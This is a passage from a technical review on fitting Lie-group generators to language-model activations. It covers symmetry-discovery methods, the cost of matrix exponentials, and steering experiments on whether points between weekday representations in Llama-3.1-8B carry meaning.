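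The method recovered the algebras of rotations in up to four dimensions and of the Lorentz group from special relativity. These tests used a few hundred random points and exact formulas for the labels. With activations, a loss above zero could come from noise or a poor optimum as easily as from a missing generator. The closure loss also acts on the whole matrix, so it can make the generators commute in directions that the pairs never reach, where a small commutator would reflect only the penalty.

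Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, read generators from a network that has already been trained. They look for matrices A that leave the output F unchanged when they move the input slightly:

∇F(x)ᵀAx = 0 at every data point x.

The unknown entries of A appear linearly, so each data point gives one linear equation. When these equations are stacked into a matrix, the solutions are its right singular vectors with singular values near zero, and the number of independent solutions is the dimension of the algebra. In a regression problem with rotation and reflection symmetry in five dimensions, the method recovered the correct generators from an ordinary network.

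LieGG requires a differentiable network, transformations that act linearly on its input, and enough data to solve for n² unknowns. If the effects of day and count add, their centred activations need only 17 dimensions, which reduces the number of unknowns to 289. A larger difficulty is that LieGG looks for changes that leave the output the same, whereas a date edit should change answers about the date. A researcher could choose an output that depends only on the count. The date generator should then be among the solutions, but so would any other matrix that leaves the count unchanged, so counterfactual pairs would still be needed to identify the date generator.

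Other methods allow generators that aren't matrices. Hu, Li and Lin (2025), in *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data*, write the velocity as a weighted sum of functions from a library that the user chooses, such as x, x² and xy. Their method, LieNLSD, finds the weights and the number of generators by solving a system of linear equations. It assumes that the data obey differential equations and estimates derivatives from nearby measurements. Prompts about whole days and counts don't provide such measurements. Even if they did, a library of all terms up to second order would need 168 weights for six coordinates and about 34 billion for 4,096.

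Ko, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Learning Infinitesimal Generators of Continuous Symmetries from Data*, replace the library with a small neural network for each velocity. They follow the velocity from a data point and score whether the result is still valid. For photographs, the score compares a pretrained network's features before and after the change, and for differential equations it measures how badly the result violates the equation. Additional penalties keep the generators smooth and different from one another. The method found the usual shifts, rotations and changes of scale in photographs. As with LieGG, the score rewards changes that preserve some property, so an edited activation could score well because it is plausible, even if it isn't the activation for the intended counterfactual, such as Wednesday.

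### Models that always commute

Cohen and Welling take the opposite approach and allow only transformations that commute. They learned their model from pairs of image patches without being told how the patches differed. Each transformation has the form

W R(φ) Wᵀ,

where W is an orthogonal matrix shared by all the transformations, and R(φ) rotates a set of separate planes by angles φ₁, φ₂ and so on. Two such transformations commute because both rotate the same planes.

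For each pair, the model calculates how likely every possible angle is in each plane, without an iterative search. A plane counts for more when both activations have large components in it. The calculation can represent several plausible angles before it takes all the planes into account, so it doesn't get stuck at a false minimum, as a search can.

The date generator would use one set of speeds for these planes and the count generator another. *LieDetect* (2023), which looks for such structure in unpaired clouds of points, gives the general rule for several independent circular motions. If the day of the week has angle θ₁ and the month has angle θ₂, every plane turns by

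ω₁θ₁ + ω₂θ₂,

with whole numbers ω₁ and ω₂. Some planes might respond only to the day, some only to the month, and some to both. So edits can commute even if they affect the same plane, and overlap between two subspaces doesn't imply that order matters.

The restriction reduces the number of free parameters and the compute needed for the exponentials, but it excludes stretching, so the uneven spacing of real weekdays would appear as error. It also excludes a count on an unbounded line, though a circle with a long period, such as the period-100 plane of the number helix, can approximate one. And if two planes always turn at the same speed as each other, the data can't determine how to divide their combined four-dimensional space into planes.

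The commuting model sets [A,B] to zero by construction, so it can't provide evidence that the edits commute and is more useful as a baseline. For the date and the count, it should predict the fourth corner at least as well as an unrestricted model, which may have fitted noise. If the unrestricted model predicts clearly better on new templates, the assumption of separate rotating planes is probably wrong, since the prompts guarantee that order has no effect. The commuting model should fail on the Q8 task.

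### Transformers with a known answer

The fitting method could be tested on small transformers with known symmetries before anyone applies it to a language model. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* trains transformers that have two blocks with one attention head each and take clouds of points in three dimensions as input. The training data include shifted, rotated, rescaled or otherwise transformed copies of these clouds, so the group is known in every case. Three-dimensional rotations don't commute with one another, and shifts don't commute with rotations or changes of scale.

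On a standard set of 3D objects, the models learned to ignore shifts, rotations or scale changes more easily one at a time than in combination. The combined groups also contain more transformations, so the extra difficulty may not come from the failure to commute.

A classifier whose output doesn't depend on rotation is a poor choice for fitting rotation generators, since its later activations may hardly change when the input rotates. In other experiments, the models predicted the direction perpendicular to the surface at each point, which should rotate with the object. The inner products of their value vectors (the vectors that attention averages) barely changed under rotation, as they would if the vectors rotated together. Measuring the rotation directly would have required knowing how it acts on the activations. The study leaves that question for future work, and fitted generators could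 help answer it.

A researcher could rotate each object about its three axes separately and fit A₁, A₂ and A₃ to the resulting activation pairs. The rotation group requires that [A₁, A₂] = A₃ on the observed activations, with the angles in radians and the usual choice of directions. Fitting the matrices separately does not guarantee this equation. An exact solution exists at the network's first linear layer, so if the fit fails there, the method is at fault. In deeper layers, failure could also mean that no single matrix describes the rotation.

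## The cost of matrix exponentials and ways to reduce it

Fitting a generator A requires recomputing exp(tA) after every change to A, and at a width of 4,096 each evaluation takes more than a trillion operations. Most of this work can be avoided if the steps are labelled. A full-width fit is then practical, and the shortage of independent pairs limits it more than computation does.

### Scaling and squaring

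The exponential series converges slowly when A is large. Standard software therefore uses the identity exp(A) = (exp(A/2ˢ)) raised to the power 2ˢ, in three steps:

1. Divide A by 2ˢ, with s large enough to make the result small. A common rule is that the largest column sum of absolute values must be below 1/2.
2. Approximate the exponential of the small matrix with the first terms of the series, or with a Padé approximant, which is a ratio of two polynomials.
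3. Square the result s times.

For the one-day weekday rotation, the largest column sum is 0.898, so s = 1. The exponential of the halved matrix rotates the plane by 25.7°. Approximating it with the series up to the fourth-power term and squaring the result moves Monday to within 0.0003 of Tuesday's position. Without the halving, the same polynomial misses by 0.005.

Matrix multiplication takes up nearly all the time needed to compute a matrix exponential. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ at a width of 4,096, while adding them takes only 1.7 × 10⁷. *Improving Matrix Exponential for Generative AI Flows* (Sastre, Faronbi and colleagues, 2025) counts the division in a Padé approximant as four thirds of a product. The highest-order Padé approximant it lists takes 7⅓ products, plus one for each squaring. It also cites a generative model whose exponentials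 took 9.28 products on average and never more than 11, at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. A reasonable estimate is therefore 10 to 20 products per exponential, or 1.4 to 2.7 trillion operations.

Better ways of evaluating the polynomial need fewer of these products. Adding the series term by term takes eight products to reach degree 8, but a scheme by Sastre and colleagues takes three. *An improved algorithm to compute the exponential of a matrix* (2017) reaches degree 18 with five. Sastre and colleagues report that their method takes less computation on average than PyTorch's built-in exponential. These schemes reduce the computation by a small factor, whereas the methods below can reduce it by a factor of thousands.

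In a dictionary of transport operators, every pair has its own coefficients and so needs its own exponential. If each exponential takes 15 matrix products, one pass through the 5,040 day pairs takes about 10¹⁶ operations, or 104 seconds on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. Finding the coefficients by trying 50 values from each of ten starting points increases the time for a single pass to over 14 hours.

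Memory is a tighter limit than time. One generator takes 67 MB in single precision (four bytes per number), and training with a common optimiser such as Adam also requires storing the gradient and two running averages, each the same size. Computing separate exponentials for a batch of 64 pairs takes 4.3 GB. Storing the results of all 15 matrix products in each exponential for the gradient calculation raises that to 64 GB.

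### The gradient of an exponential

To improve A, the fit needs to know how exp(A) responds to a small change E. The Fréchet derivative L(A,E) is the first-order part of that response. It generally differs from exp(A)E because A and E may not commute. *Nonparametric Modeling of Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) describes a popular way to compute it, due to Van Loan, which places both matrices in a larger one:

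exp([[A, E],[0, A]]) = [[exp(A), L(A,E)],[0, exp(A)]].

If A is a single number a and E = 1, the upper right entry is eᵃ, the ordinary derivative of eᵃ.

Exponentiating this matrix directly costs eight times as much as exponentiating A, because its width is twice as large. But its blocks repeat, and multiplying two matrices of this form takes only three products of the original size:

[[P, Q],[0, P]] [[R, S],[0, R]] = [[PR, PS + QR],[0, PR]].

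This agrees with the estimate in *Closed-form geodesics and trust-region method to calculate Riemannian logarithms* (2021) that the exponential and its derivative together require about three times as much computation as the exponential alone. *A New Algorithm for Computing the Exponential of a Block Triangular Matrix* (2024) explains how to extend an existing algorithm to compute the exponential and its derivative at once.

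Calculating a separate Fréchet derivative for each of A's 16.8 million entries would be impractical, but working backwards from the loss requires only one. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to exp(A), then the gradient with respect to A is L(Aᵀ, G). Automatic differentiation (software that applies the chain rule to every operation) also works backwards, but *Nonparametric Modeling of Continuous-Time Markov Chains* cites a case where a purpose-built version was substantially faster.

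### One exponential for thousands of pairs

All pairs with the same step can share an exponential. If we count each of the 5,040 day pairs once, in the direction of its shorter step, the only steps are +1, +2 and +3. The fit computes exp(A), squares it to get exp(2A), and multiplies the two to get exp(3A). Pairs with the same step also share a gradient calculation, because their contributions to G add up.

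One update, including the gradient, then takes about as much computation as 53 dense products, compared with about 227,000 for separate exponentials. On the same processor, 10,000 updates would take 12 minutes instead of 36 days. Listing each pair in both directions adds only the work of computing exp(−A).

Grouping loses no accuracy, but it only works when the steps are known and repeat. It helps less when each count has its own position on a scale, because the twelve counts can then have 66 different steps, though this is still far fewer than the 9,240 count pairs. Grouping does not help if every pair has a free coefficient.

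### Moving an activation without forming the matrix

When steps differ from pair to pair, the fit can calculate exp(tA)x without calculating exp(tA). It divides t into N parts and, for each part, replaces the current vector v with

v + (t/N)Av + (t/N)²A²v/2! + …

Each new term requires multiplying A by a vector once, which takes 3.4 × 10⁷ operations. If 50 multiplications are enough, the total is 1.7 × 10⁹ operations, about 1,200 times fewer than computing an exponential with 15 dense products takes.

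*Computing the Action of the Matrix Exponential* (Al-Mohy and Higham, 2011) presents an algorithm of this kind that works for any square matrix and needs only an error tolerance as a setting. It can also return the vectors at evenly spaced values of t. The integral for the gradient of one pair combines two such sequences, one starting from the activation and one from the error, so adding up their outer products gives the gradient without a dense exponential. The Python library SciPy includes the algorithm as `expm_multiply`.

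The saving shrinks for long steps, because the number of multiplications grows roughly in proportion to the size of tA, whereas scaling and squaring needs only one more squaring each time tA doubles. It also shrinks when many pairs share a step. With the figures above, a dense exponential takes less compute beyond about 1,200 pairs per step, and the prompt grid has 1,680.

The operation count can also be a poor guide to running time on a graphics processor. *A highly accurate drag solver for multi-fluid dust and gas hydrodynamics* (2025) describes a family of Taylor-based exponential algorithms as memory-bound, meaning that moving numbers takes longer than doing arithmetic on them. Multiplying a full-width matrix by one vector is also memory-bound, because it reads 67 MB and uses each number only once. Processing many activations together uses each number many times per read.

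### Fewer dimensions and lower rank

Projection to a subspace saves the most. Let the columns of U be 64 perpendicular unit vectors in activation space, and let the generator be UBUᵀ, where B is a 64 × 64 matrix. Then

exp(tUBUᵀ) = I + U(exp(tB) − I)Uᵀ.

The formula is exact for generators of this form and leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. A matrix product takes 64³ = 262,144 times fewer operations than at full width, and B takes 16 KB of memory. Computing a separate exponential for each of the 5,040 day pairs takes less than a third of the operations in one full-width product. With grouped steps, a fit of 10,000 updates takes fewer operations than one full-width exponential.

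Gabel and colleagues gave the same reason for moving from 784 pixels to a 25-dimensional code, which reduces the computation for each matrix product by a factor of about 31,000. Unlike their nonlinear encoder, a fixed linear projection can't change which group the generator belongs to, but it can miss part of the edit or a direction that affects the edit, such as the one for the count.

The leading directions of the activation differences are an easy choice for U. A more careful choice uses the model's behaviour. In small networks trained to count, Grant and colleagues learned a rotation of the hidden state that gathers the count into a few coordinates. They trained the rotation so that swapping those coordinates between two inputs would change the output as a changed count should. This method favours directions the network uses over directions along which its activations merely vary, but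 it requires running the network many times.

A low-rank generator is slightly more flexible. Write A = UVᵀ, where U and V are now any two matrices with 4,096 rows and r columns. Every power of A contains the small matrix VᵀU:

(UVᵀ)ᵏ = U(VᵀU)ᵏ⁻¹Vᵀ.

Substituting this into the exponential series gives

exp(UVᵀ) = I + Uφ(VᵀU)Vᵀ, where φ(z) = (eᶻ − 1)/z = 1 + z/2! + z²/3! + …

The series for φ is safer than the fraction because VᵀU may have no inverse. A step of t replaces U with tU. At r = 64, forming VᵀU takes 3.4 × 10⁷ operations, and the remaining products involve only 64 × 64 matrices. Sastre and colleagues evaluate a slightly modified version of this series to degree 15 with four small products, while the term-by-term method takes 15.

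The generators discussed so far have very low rank. With the constant coordinate attached, the generator for a difference vector has rank one and VᵀU = 0, so φ equals 1 and the formula reduces to adding the vector. The weekday rotation has rank two, and the number helix has rank nine. A low-rank generator can use one set of directions to determine the change and another to apply it, while the projected form uses the same subspace for both. If the chosen rank is too small, the fit omits part of the edit, and there are too few directions to represent all the separate planes.

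### Shared eigenvectors

Suppose all the generators have the form Aₘ = PDₘP⁻¹, with the same eigenvectors in P and a diagonal matrix Dₘ for each generator. Then

exp(Σ cₘAₘ) = P exp(Σ cₘDₘ) P⁻¹,

and the exponential in the middle consists of 4,096 ordinary exponentials of numbers. For rotations, these numbers are complex, or P can be real and the diagonal can contain 2 × 2 blocks. Applying the edit takes two multiplications by a full-width matrix, or 6.7 × 10⁷ operations. The fit can transform all activations by P⁻¹ once, then try many coefficients cheaply, which makes this form attractive when steps are unknown. If P is orthogonal, errors have the same size in both sets of coordinates.

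The gradient also takes less computation. *Stable Matrix Parametrizations and Structured Adjoints for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (2026), which concerns random processes that drift back towards an average, uses blocks of width one and two. The Fréchet derivative then separates into a small, independent calculation for each pair of blocks.

The drawbacks are the same as for Cohen and Welling's rotating planes. All the generators commute, and none can move a count along a straight line, because the generator of that motion, [[0, 1],[0, 0]], doesn't have enough independent eigenvectors to be written as PDP⁻¹.

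### First-order fits and logarithms

Replacing exp(tA) with the first-order form I + tA reduces each prediction to one matrix–vector multiplication.

For a weekday rotation of 51.4°, the first-order form moves Monday to a point 0.39 radii away from Tuesday. This error is 45% of the distance from Monday to Tuesday, which gives an R² of 0.79. At 6°, the angle between the paired digits in Connor and Rozell's experiment, the error is about 5% of the distance moved.

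These figures use the correct A. Fitting the first-order approximation to one-day pairs can hide the problem, because the fitted matrix can differ from A. If T is the true one-day map, the matrix T − I fits every one-day pair perfectly, since I + (T − I) = T. The two-day prediction is then I + 2(T − I) = 2T − I instead of T², which places Wednesday at (0.247, 1.564) instead of (−0.223, 0.975).

Another approach is to use the fitting procedure's usual starting value, A = log T, without further fitting, where T comes from regression on the one-day pairs. Even at full width, computing the logarithm takes perhaps as much work as a few dozen dense matrix products, which is negligible compared with thousands of exponentials. But it doesn't use pairs more than one day apart, and T may have no real logarithm or more than one.

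The logarithm can also magnify errors in T. Yue and colleagues give the derivative of the principal logarithm as

L_log(T, E) = ∫₀¹ (u(T − I) + I)⁻¹ E (u(T − I) + I)⁻¹ du.

For a 1 × 1 matrix T = x, a small error E changes the logarithm by about E/x. An error of 0.001 in an eigenvalue of 0.01 therefore changes the logarithm by about 0.1. A regression with too few pairs can produce eigenvalues of exactly zero, and then no logarithm exists. Fitting T − I with a penalty on its size avoids this because it leaves directions that don't appear in the pairs unchanged.

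Fast rotations are also sensitive to errors. If an error stretches one axis of a plane and shrinks the other, taking the logarithm multiplies the error by θ/sin θ, where θ is the angle of rotation. This factor is 1.15 for the weekday plane that turns by 51.4° a day and 6.2 for one that turns by 154.3°. A few rounds of gradient descent on all the steps can then correct some of the error.

### Measured savings in vision research

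When the steps are unknown, the coefficient search often takes the most computation. *Manifold Contrastive Learning with Variational Lie Group Operators* (Fallah, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with a neural network that takes both members of a pair and predicts a centre and spread for each coefficient. The method draws several sets of coefficients from these distributions and can keep the set with the lowest error.

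Training was about 16 times faster with the network than with a standard iterative search, and with enough samples, the network's error matched that of the search. The speedup was measured on 5,000 synthetic points on a rolled-up sheet, not on images. On the largest image dataset, training a network with the operators took about 24 hours, compared with 9 hours without them, so learning operators still added considerable time.

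Fallah and colleagues also divided each 512-number feature vector into eight segments and gave each segment its own 64 × 64 operators. For a dictionary of 128 operators, this reduced the parameters from 33.6 million to 4.2 million, with little effect on classification accuracy. However, the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of directions they use, fell from 5.87 without blocks to 5.25 with blocks of 64 and 3.32 with blocks of 16. Their network could adapt its features to the blocks because it was trained together with the operators. A frozen language model can't adapt this way, and its weekday plane may involve coordinates from every segment.

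Ancelin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MANGO*, removed the coefficient search by using transformations of known size. They rotated or thickened handwritten digits by a chosen amount and gave each transformation a separate block of the autoencoder's code. They compared the time per batch of 64 images with Connor and Rozell's method:

| Width of the code | Connor and Rozell's method | MANGO |
|---|---|---|
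| 16 | 6.90 s | 0.18 s |
| 32 | 20.52 s | 0.18 s |
| 64 | 72.54 s | 0.20 s |
| 128 | 319.50 s | 0.20 s |

Full training took 12 minutes instead of 138 hours, a factor of 690, although the paper's abstract reports only a hundredfold speedup. The comparison changes several things at once: the steps are known, the blocks are small, and training has one phase instead of three. Exponentials already take very little compute at a width of 16, so the 38-fold difference at that width probably comes mainly from avoiding the coefficient search. Labelled counterfactual pairs provide that part of the speedup without blocks.

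Separate blocks also force the transformations to commute. Ancelin and colleagues trained the encoder to put rotation and thickness in different coordinates, but the date and count directions in a language model may overlap.

Both sets of timings predate 2025, and neither comes from a language model.

### Growth, uneven matrices and low precision

If an eigenvalue of A has a positive real part a, the activation grows by a factor of eᵃᵗ along the corresponding direction. With a = 0.05, it grows by 5% over one count, 73% from 2 to 13, and about 1,700-fold from 1 to 150, the range of the character-count curve. Growth this large can dominate the loss before training has produced a useful fit. Fallah and colleagues started their operators with almost purely imaginary eigenvalues, which rotate vectors with hardly any growth, and limited the size of each gradient.

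Forcing the eigenvalues of A to have negative real parts prevents growth in the forward edit, exp(tA), but the reverse edit, exp(−tA), grows. For edits that run both ways over long ranges, the real parts should be close to zero.

Some matrices are awkward even when their eigenvalues are harmless. A matrix is normal if it commutes with its own transpose, as rotations do. A date generator with a centre that depends on the count is not normal, and its off-diagonal entries can be large. Sastre and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with

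W = [[1, 10],[0, −1]].

The simple scaling rule, based on W's column sum of 11, gives five squarings. Because W² = I, the powers of W never grow, and a method based on the norms of those powers gives none. The unnecessary squarings take time and add rounding error. Using shared eigenvectors doesn't solve the problem, because the eigenvectors of W are only 11.3° apart, and converting to and from those coordinates can magnify errors about tenfold. Rescaling the coordinates before the fit often helps by reducing the large entries.

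Squaring is riskier at low precision because it amplifies rounding errors. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, has a relative rounding error of up to about 0.0039. An error of 0.0039 radians in the scaled rotation grows to 7.2° after five squarings, almost as large as the unevenness of the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B. Fallah and colleagues found in 2023 that the available software had no 16-bit matrix exponential.

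Library routines can also give inaccurate results without warning. *Dynamic Simulations of Strongly Coupled Spin Ensembles* (2026) reports that results from the matrix exponential function in the programming language Julia differed significantly from MATLAB's, and from those of the same Julia function in double precision. The comparisons included matrices with entries of very different sizes. In a 64-dimensional subspace, double precision takes very little extra computation, so the fit can use it even if the language model runs in 16-bit precision.

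### Choosing a method

The operation counts below are for a width of 4,096 and leave out the gradient.

| Method | Approximate cost | Restriction | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dense exponentials | 2 × 10¹² operations per pair | None on the generator | Checking other methods on a few pairs |
| Grouping by step | One exponential, plus one product for each longer step | Known steps that repeat | Labelled date and count pairs |
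| exp(tA)x directly | 1.7 × 10⁹ per pair | Slower for long steps | Pairs with individual coefficients |
| Projection to 64 dimensions | 8 × 10⁶ per exponential | No change outside the subspace | First choice for a frozen model |
| Rank-64 generator | 4 × 10⁷ per exponential | Limited number of directions | Edits whose subspace is unknown |
| Shared eigenvectors | 7 × 10⁷ per pair | Generators commute, no straight-line counts | Rotations with unknown steps |
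| First-order form | 3 × 10⁷ per pair | Small steps | Starting value for a full fit |
| One-step map, then logarithm | One regression and one logarithm | One-step pairs, and a real logarithm must exist | Clean data, or a starting value |

The compute needed for matrix exponentials is an obstacle when every pair has unknown coefficients, or when an encoder and its operators train together for hundreds of thousands of updates. It can also matter for full-width fits to very large and varied prompt sets, which have enough data to justify a large matrix.

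For the grid of 1,680 prompts, the shortage of independent activations is a more serious problem than computing time. Grouping makes a full-width fit possible in minutes, but many generators fit the grouped pairs equally well, and faster computation would not narrow them down. Projecting to 64 dimensions reduces the requirement to 65 independent starting activations, one of them for the constant coordinate, which individual prompts may supply.

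The error curves help identify which limit applies. If the training error is still falling when time runs out, faster computation may help. If the training error is close to zero while the error on new templates stays high, the fit needs more varied prompts or a smaller generator.

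## Whether the path between observed values is real

More prompts about whole days can improve the fit of exp(A), but they can't show whether exp(A/2)h, the activation that a generator places half a day after h, means anything to the model. Three claims about that activation need different evidence:

1. The fit matches observed values. exp(A) carries Monday to Tuesday, even in sentences that the fit never used.
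2. Natural inputs produce the intermediate values. Some ordinary prompt gives an activation near exp(A/2)h.
3. The model treats those values as intermediate. If a researcher inserts exp(A/2)h, the later layers respond as they should to a time between Monday and Tuesday.

Held-out pairs test only whether the fitted transformation matches observed values. Finding natural prompts whose activations lie halfway between those values wouldn't show that the model uses the halfway point, because a prompt can shift an activation without affecting the computation that follows. A model could also respond sensibly to a halfway activation that no prompt produces.

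### How separate points produce a smooth curve

A generator gives a halfway activation for any set of values, related or not. Take seven unrelated nouns, and suppose their activations are perpendicular vectors of equal length, e₁ to e₇. Put them in any order. A rotation carries each noun to the next and the last back to the first, and its slowest generator gives this activation after half a step:

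exp(A/2)e₁ = 0.64e₁ + 0.64e₂ − 0.23e₃ + 0.16e₄ − 0.14e₅ + 0.16e₆ − 0.23e₇.

The result has the same length as the original vectors and lies equally far from the first two nouns. There is nothing halfway between "piano" and "trout", even though the result looks like a reasonable midpoint. A spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, also passes through all seven activations and gives a point between each pair.

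A smooth curve in a plot of principal components is weak evidence too. Suppose that each extra box, from two to thirteen, adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the previous ones. The activations then form a staircase with a corner at every count. But the i-th count's coordinate on the k-th principal component is proportional to cos(πk(i − ½)/12), so the first two components show a smooth horseshoe. They account for 77% of the variation, yet the corners are not visible in the plot. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on work by Shinn, warns more generally that methods for reducing the number of dimensions optimise particular statistics of the data, and that the pattern that looks simplest can mislead.

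Horseshoes also appear when a method uses only information about which points are close together. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied a technique that turns a table of distances into a map. Given the exact distances d between evenly spaced points on a line, the technique produces a straight line. Replacing d with 1 − exp(−d) makes large distances more alike, and the line bends into a horseshoe. Karkada and colleagues assumed the same exponential fall-off when they derived that years lie on an open curve.

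Diaconis and colleagues mapped 401 members of the United States House of Representatives using 669 votes from 2005. The map had two horseshoes, one for each party. According to their theory, the order along each horseshoe reflects how far left or right the members are, although the most extreme members sit slightly inside the tips. But a point between two neighbouring members doesn't correspond to anyone. Likewise, a curve of weekdays or counts can show that a model represents their order without showing that it represents values between them.

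### Smooth steering near the output

In May 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues presented evidence that curves through activations matter to a model's behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For each topic, they fitted a cubic spline exactly through the centroids for the possible answers, taken at the final token in layer 28 of 32. The curves were closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

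They fitted a second spline to the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output consisted of the probabilities of the seven days and the total probability of all other tokens. They took square roots of the probabilities, which makes ordinary distance between outputs proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the activation spline has the right shape, distances along it should match distances along the output spline.

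| Task | Correlation, along the activation spline | Correlation, straight lines | Departure from natural outputs, spline steering | Departure, straight-line steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations show that activations and outputs share an order and roughly a spacing, but they don't test whether natural activations fill the gaps between centroids. For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues added four points along the spline between each pair of centroids, so 84 of the 91 points were interpolated. The age comparison used only the 91 real centroids, but distances along any two curves that visit the ages in the same order, with fairly even steps, will be highly correlated.

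The steering results in the last two columns are stronger evidence. For each pair of values, the researchers replaced the layer-28 activation with 50 successive points along the spline or along a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the spline, probability moved through the days in order, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day. Departure is the total distance of these outputs from the output spline, using a related measure called the Bhattacharyya distance. It was on average 2.8 times smaller for spline steering than for straight-line steering.

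Part of the spline edit's advantage may come from how much of the activation each edit replaced. The spline edit changed only the 64 leading components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight-line edit replaced everything. The comparison is also most informative for long moves, because the two paths are close together on short ones. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of a straight line between neighbouring days is only 10% closer to the centre than the circle is.

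Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output spline and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the fitted activation spline with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. The search didn't require the activations to follow that spline, so the result adds some independent support for the curve's shape.

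All four tasks require a whole value as the answer. At points on the path between Monday and Tuesday, the model divides its output probability between the two names. That could mean that the model represents a time between the two days, represents uncertainty about which day is right, or only combines two scores near the output. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities.

### Seven sensitivity minima at an early layer

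In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested the same kind of weekday curve much earlier in the model. They fitted a closed spline through the centroids at the weekday token in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. To steer a sentence, they subtracted the centroid for its own day from the activation and added the target point on the spline. This left the rest of the activation unchanged. They measured the response at the final full stop.

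Moving around the ring at a constant speed changed the output slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. The activations in later layers followed the same pattern, and the contrast grew with depth.

The researchers also measured how sensitive the layer-28 activation is to small changes in the layer-2 activation, using the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the first vector with respect to the second. They calculated it at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, using 70 prompts. Sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each weekday. These low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like spokes.

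The table divides the sensitivity between days by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the centroids' span | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

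Earlier experiments found that small changes to natural activations often have little effect later in the model, while activations near the boundaries between stable regions are much more sensitive. The seven minima therefore suggest that the weekdays, but not the points between them, are natural states. The evidence is strongest for movement along the ring. Across all directions, the contrast is only 12% in Llama and almost absent in GPT-2 XL.

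The weekday tokens might have caused the pattern, because steering greatly changes their scores. When Gupta and colleagues removed all 14 of them from the output distribution, the response shrank but the seven peaks remained. The tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern weren't weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekdays' vectors than those of random tokens were.

A step-like response is compatible with a continuous variable. The answer to "What day is it?" should be the same on Monday morning and Monday evening, so even a model that tracked time perfectly would respond in steps. A better test uses an output that should change during the day, such as the hour.

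### Time of day, uncertainty and ordinary text

Because phrases such as "very late" produced small shifts, Engels and colleagues suggested that the angle around the circle might represent time continuously. If so, "Monday night" should produce an activation near exp(A/2)h.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times. The shifts went in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, but they were too small. Neighbouring weekdays are about 51° apart, so clock times that cover almost a whole day should spread over most of that angle. The largest shift was the 6.30° mentioned earlier, no more than unrelated phrases produce. The model did represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between the centroids for different hours lay outside the weekday plane, and the main axis for clock time was at 88° to that plane.

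The steering test used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If angle represents time, moving halfway to a neighbouring day on the ring should change the predicted hour by up to 12 hours. The average change was less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random move of the same size changed the prediction by less than 0.03 hours. Moving the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, with the part along the ring removed, changed the prediction by −1.8 hours in one direction and +1.1 hours in the other.

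Engels and colleagues' observation therefore still holds, but their interpretation has lost most of its support. Llama-3.1-8B represents a time between Monday noon and Tuesday noon mostly in another direction. A date generator fitted to whole days cannot find that direction, because its pairs keep the time of day fixed.

Points between days might instead represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly each sentence favoured one day, and read the layer-28 activation at the full stop. As the two days became equally likely, activations moved towards the centre of the ring, reducing their mean radius by 21–27%, but stayed near the spoke for one day or the other. For pairs of days two apart, the mean radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43, while the distance from the nearest spoke hardly changed (0.19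 and 0.22 days).

Averaging all the equally balanced prompts would have hidden the separate clusters, because the average of a Monday cluster and a Wednesday cluster lies between them. The researchers analysed the clusters separately, but those for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly. The evidence that uncertainty does not produce intermediate activations is therefore weakest between neighbouring days such as Monday and Tuesday, where exp(A/2)h lies.

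The last test used 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. The researchers used 16,879 excerpts to find the weekday plane in layer 28 and analysed the other 32,799. Activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were 0.90 ring radii apart. Many activations therefore lay between days, which could look like evidence for a continuous ring.

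To find the cause, they replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six. The context mostly moved all seven activations together. Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven activations reduced the spread to 0.23 radii and revealed seven separate clusters. A natural activation near exp(A/2)h can therefore represent an ordinary Tuesday in a context that has moved the whole ring.

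Gupta and colleagues note that the high sensitivity between days could partly reflect the spline they chose. They add that researchers don't fully understand why stable regions exist, and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations. They studied only weekdays, which take discrete values, and leave continuously varying concepts such as colour for future work.

### Why the steering layer changes the result

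The two sets of steering results are compatible because they come from different parts of the model. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the final token in layer 28, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer. Gupta and colleagues steered the weekday token in layer 2, so almost all of the model's layers could still amplify or suppress the change.

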